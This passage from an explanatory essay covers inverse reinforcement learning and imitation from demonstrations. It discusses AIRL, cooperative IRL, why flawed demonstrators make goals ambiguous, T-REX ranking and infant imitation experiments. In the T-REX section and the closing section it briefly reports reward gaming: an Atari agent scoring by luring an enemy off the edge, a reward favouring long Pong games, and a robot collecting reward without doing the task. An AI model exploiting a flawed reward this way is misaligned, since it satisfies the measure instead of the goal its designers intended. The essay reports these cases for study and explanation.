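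D(s, a, s′) = exp(f) / [ exp(f) + π(a | s) ]

f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here π is the learner's current policy, and g and h are neural networks. The two h terms have the form of a shaping bonus, so they can account for the value of being in a promising state, leaving g to represent only the reward. In the fan example, g would be higher when the fan is running and would not depend on the button. The engineer then discards h and trains a new policy in the new kitchen with g as its reward.

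Fu and colleagues proved that g equals the true reward, up to a constant, under three conditions:

- The true reward depends only on the current state.
- The same action in the same state always has the same result.
- All the states are "linked". Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them.

The last condition matters, for example, when a machine can choose where on the board to cut but its knife must alternate between up and down at every step. Every policy spends the same amount of time with the knife up, so a bonus for "up" would change nothing, and we can't tell from the recordings whether the true reward includes one. This would matter for a robot that can hold its knife still, because the bonus could change which policy is best. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that some environments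 meet the linking condition and still don't yield a transferable reward, and proposes a test based on the rank of the transition matrix instead.

In the main experiment, a simulated four-legged ant learned to run, and then the researchers shrank and disabled two of its legs. Training on the state-only reward taught the ant to turn round and crawl with its hind legs. It scored 130.3, compared with 315.5 for training on the true reward and −58.8 for the policy that GAIL had learned for the healthy ant. In a maze whose wall moved after training, only the state-only version of AIRL reached the goal consistently. The other methods had learned to reward the old path, which the wall now blocked.

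Restricting the reward to states can hurt performance. On HalfCheetah, with no change of body, AIRL scored 1,839 when its reward could depend on actions and 892 when it couldn't. This may be because the true reward there depends on more than the current state. Similarly, in the kitchen, a state-only reward can favour a chopped carrot, but it can't favour chopping quietly unless the state includes the noise.

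AIRL also needs the demonstrator's actions, and in these experiments both agents used the same state representation. It therefore addresses only the dynamics gap, and the other gaps require the methods for bridging viewpoints and bodies.

### Learning a goal without adopting it

A robot can recover someone's reward function correctly and still be wrong to maximise it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a person who gets coffee in the morning. A robot can infer from this that coffee is rewarding to the person, but it should not come to want coffee for itself.

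Third-person imitation is prone to this mistake because a correspondence puts the learner in the demonstrator's place. If a video ends with someone holding a full cup, a robot rewarded for matching the final frame is rewarded for holding the cup itself. The problem arises with eating, resting or fetching something for oneself, but not with chopping the carrot, because a chopped carrot is the same whoever wanted it.

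Hadfield-Menell and colleagues regard this flaw as easy to fix. The robot should always aim to maximise the person's reward, which it learns about by watching them. They consider it harder to fix another flaw, which is that inverse reinforcement learning assumes the person acts as if nobody were watching. Making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make it. A good teacher would explain the steps, show where the spare coffee is and let the robot try.

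They therefore model the situation as a game between a person and a robot. Both can see the state and each other's actions, and both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state, the person's action, the robot's action and a parameter θ that describes what the person wants. Only the person knows θ. The rules don't require the person to teach the robot, but the person gains by doing so, because a robot that knows θ earns more reward for both.

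In one example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially treats every θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The person goes first and makes two items. Then the robot makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples.

| The person makes | Worth | The robot then makes | Worth | Total |
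|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.9 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.0 |

Making two staples is the best the person can do alone, but it leads the robot to conclude that θ is between 0 and 0.5, and so to make only staples. By giving up 0.02 in the demonstration, the person gains 4.1, so the best demonstration for teaching is not always the best performance of the task.

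In a simulated grid with rewards in several places, an expert demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so a robot watching it learned little about the rest of the grid. A demonstrator who was trying to teach visited both good spots, and the robot's estimate of the reward was much closer to the truth. Over 500 random reward functions, teaching demonstrations beat expert ones on every measure. The robot also did best when it expected the demonstrator to be good but not perfect, because many different rewards can lead to the same perfect path.

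When a robot learns from video, it matters whether the demonstrator is trying to teach. An expert filmed cooking dinner isn't thinking about the robot, but an instructor might hold the knife up to the camera or cut one slice very slowly. GAIL would copy the instructor's pauses and slow movements too, because it matches how often the demonstrator visits each state.

The game is hard to put into practice. Working out the best pair of policies assumes that someone can program the person as well as the robot, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "clearly infeasible". Such games were also intractable until 2018, according to that year's *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which uses the example of a person and a robot preparing a meal together. A robot learning from an internet video also loses most of the cooperation, because it can't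 ask the cook in the video a question.

### Telling goals from mistakes

So far we have assumed that the demonstrator knows what to do. Now suppose the cook lets the onions burn every evening. Several explanations would fit what the robot observes.

| What the cook wants | How the cook turns wants into actions |
|---|---|
| Golden onions | Competently, except for forgetting the pan |
| Burnt onions | Perfectly |
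| Nothing in particular | By following a fixed routine, whatever the reward |
| Anything but golden onions | By doing the opposite of what the first cook would do with the same wants |

All four cooks behave identically, so more recordings of their evenings wouldn't help. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable planner, their term for the rule that turns a reward into behaviour. For example, a planner could ignore the reward and produce that behaviour regardless. So an agent that knows a person's complete policy but assumes nothing about the planner has learned nothing about what the person wants.

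A flawed cook creates a worse ambiguity than the two fans do. The robot could, in theory, resolve the ambiguity of the fans by watching optimal behaviour under every possible set of dynamics, but watching a flawed cook in more kitchens won't necessarily reveal which actions are flaws.

A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, and argue that it favours the wrong answers:

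1. Any correct explanation generates the cook's behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. "The cook follows this routine and wants nothing" is only slightly longer than a description of the routine, so it is close to the minimum. So is "the cook is rewarded for doing exactly what the cook does".
3. The explanation that a person would give has to specify which actions are mistakes, how large they are and when they happen. That takes extra information.
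4. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the program, so "wants golden onions" and "wants anything but" are about equally simple.

The second and fourth steps depend on using a reasonable programming language, which nobody has defined precisely. The third is a conjecture, supported by evidence such as the variety of people's judgements about what is rational. The argument also starts with almost no knowledge of the planner, whereas an engineer filming a professional chopping carrots can safely assume that most of the cuts are intentional. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that inverse reinforcement learning can work well on well-specified problems, but they argue that the assumption of competence has to come from somewhere other than the recording. They call such assumptions "normative" and observe that people must share many of them, since we often agree about what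 someone else was trying to do.

Methods that infer a goal from demonstrations usually assume that people choose better actions more often but make random errors. Under this assumption, a robot could recognize burnt onions as a mistake if a cook burns them one evening in ten. But if the cook makes a systematic error and burns them every evening, the robot would conclude that burnt onions are the goal.

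### Ranking the attempts

One way to supply the missing judgement is to say which attempts were better. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) trained a reward function on ranked demonstrations without recorded actions. Their method, T-REX, adds up the predicted reward r̂(s) over the states of two attempts, A and B, to get totals R_A and R_B. It then estimates the probability that B is the better one as

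P(B better than A) = exp(R_B) / [ exp(R_A) + exp(R_B) ]

Training adjusts r̂ until these probabilities agree with the ranking. If two attempts have total rewards of 2 and 3, the second has a 0.73 probability of ranking higher. A reward of zero everywhere gives 0.5 for every pair, so any ranked pair is evidence against it. A reversed reward puts the attempts in the wrong order. The ranking therefore rules out two of the explanations that a preference for simplicity couldn't.

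Ranking the demonstrations also allows the learner to surpass the demonstrator. If the third-best cook cuts evenly, the second-best more evenly and the best more evenly still, the learned reward may keep rising for cuts more even than any in the recordings. Brown and colleagues tested this method, T-REX, on eight Atari games, with 12 demonstrations per game from partly trained agents. It beat the best demonstration in seven games. The table shows five of the eight.

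| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 0.28 |
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 356 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 0 |

High scores don't always mean that the learned reward was right. In Q*bert, the learned reward matched the real score poorly on new play, and the agent got most of its points by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge, which no demonstration showed. In Pong, the reward came to favour long games over winning ones. In Hero, a reward learned from demonstrations that scored thousands of points produced an agent that scored none.

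These rankings came from the games' true scores, which an engineer in a kitchen doesn't have. Brown and colleagues also asked online workers to compare videos of the demonstrations. The workers' majority view, with ties dropped, was right for 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. With these rankings, T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. For simulated robots, the researchers ranked the attempts by when the demonstrator made them, assuming that learners improve with practice. This worked about as well as the true ranking in most cases.

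A ranking helps only if people judge better than they perform. Someone who forgets the onions and burns them will rank the burnt batch last, but someone who has never learned how golden onions taste may not. The demonstrations also came from the learner's own game or body, so the results don't show whether ranking a cook's attempts would produce a useful reward for a gripper.

### How children read intentions

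People can learn from flawed demonstrations without any rankings, apparently from an early age. Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, showed 18-month-old children an adult who tried and failed to do something with each of five unfamiliar objects. One was a small dumbbell that could be pulled apart. The adult pulled at its ends, but a hand slipped off each time. The children then had the object for 20 seconds.

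| What the children saw first | Trials in which they did the intended act |
|---|---|
| Three failed attempts | 80% |
| The completed act, three times | 76% |
| The adult handling the object in other ways | 20% |
| Nothing | 24% |

Each group had ten children. Those who had seen only failed attempts did the intended act as often as those who had seen it completed, and about as quickly. A robot trained by GAIfO on the same failed attempts would have learned to copy the failed movements, including the slip of the hand.

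In a second experiment with 60 children, half saw a person fail to pull the dumbbell apart and half saw a mechanical device make nearly the same movements, with pincers that slipped off the ends. Of the children who watched the person, 60% then pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10% of those who watched the device. Meltzoff concluded that children at this age see people, but not objects, as having goals. If so, they make an assumption about the planner, as in the last argument, but only when they watch a person.

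In *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"*, Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002) tested simpler explanations. Children might learn what the objects can do, or notice which parts the adult brings close together, without considering what the adult intends. When the researchers counted only each child's first action, children who had seen the completed act did better.

Gergely, Bekkering and Király reported in 2002 that 14-month-olds who saw an adult switch on a touch-activated lamp with her forehead usually copied her if her hands were free, but not if she was using them to hold a blanket around herself. They proposed that infants reason about why she used her head, inferring that she had some reason to if her hands were free, but that they could use their own hands if hers were occupied.

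Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012) replicated the result in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, then added two conditions. They suspected that an adult wrapped in a blanket was simply distracting.

| Condition | Infants who used their heads |
|---|---|
| Hands free | 10 of 14 |
| Hands holding the blanket | 4 of 14 |
| Hands holding the blanket, after five minutes of play with the wrapped adult | 11 of 15 |
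| Hands free, with two red smiley faces on the table | 8 of 15 |

Once the infants were used to the blanket, most copied the head touch, even though the adult still had an obvious reason not to use her hands. The reasoning account predicts the opposite. The smiley-face result is weaker because it didn't differ significantly from either of the original conditions.

On a third account, infants copy what their own bodies can match. They put their hands on the table when they lean forward, so they copy an adult who does the same. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* (2017) describes experiments that support this account, and reports no sign of rational inference in its own experiments. However, in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012) think that other explanations fit the main evidence for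 the account. The account also doesn't explain why Beisert and colleagues' infants copied an adult whose hands were under a blanket.

The lamp experiments are therefore poor evidence that infants work out the reasons for an action. The failed attempts are better evidence that toddlers go beyond the movements they see, though how they do so is unsettled. Toddlers also copy movements that seem to have no purpose. Of the ten children who saw the adult in Meltzoff's study handle the objects in other ways, nine repeated at least one of those movements.

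### The reward specification in the settings

A robot doesn't interpret demonstrations this way unless an engineer builds that in. The engineer never specifies the reward for a good chop, but makes other choices that affect which behaviour earns the most reward.

| The engineer's choice | Where it appears | What it tells the learner |
|---|---|---|
| Which recordings to label as failures | The 2017 method | What counts as doing the task badly |
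| How far apart the compared frames are | The 2017 method | How quickly good behaviour should have a visible effect |
| Giving later frames higher scores | DIFF-IL, ReWiND | The task progresses steadily towards its end |
| Comparing only with final frames | XIRL | How the learner gets there doesn't matter |
| Restricting the reward to states | AIRL | Effort and manner matter only if the state records them |
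| How to measure distance between states | GWIL | Which errors matter most |
| Which attempts to rank higher | T-REX | What counts as an improvement |

T-REX also contains a version of the third choice. For most of the Atari games, it trained on pairs of short clips in which the clip from the better attempt started no earlier in the game than the clip from the worse one. Brown and colleagues found that this worked better than choosing clips at random, and suggest this is partly because it encourages rewards that rise as the game goes on.

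Making most of these choices is easier than writing a reward function. People can often tell which of two carrots is better cut even if they can't say how many points an even slice is worth. But these choices can go wrong in the same way as a written reward. For example, a robot rewarded for later frames can get the reward by going to the box without the pen.

A gap between compared frames that works for one task can also fail when an engineer reuses it for another. Comparing frames four steps apart suits a simulated arm that reaches its target in a few dozen steps. But when a sauce has to simmer for an hour and is filmed at 20 frames per second, four steps last only a fifth of a second, and the two frames look the same whether the cook is watching the pan or has left the room.
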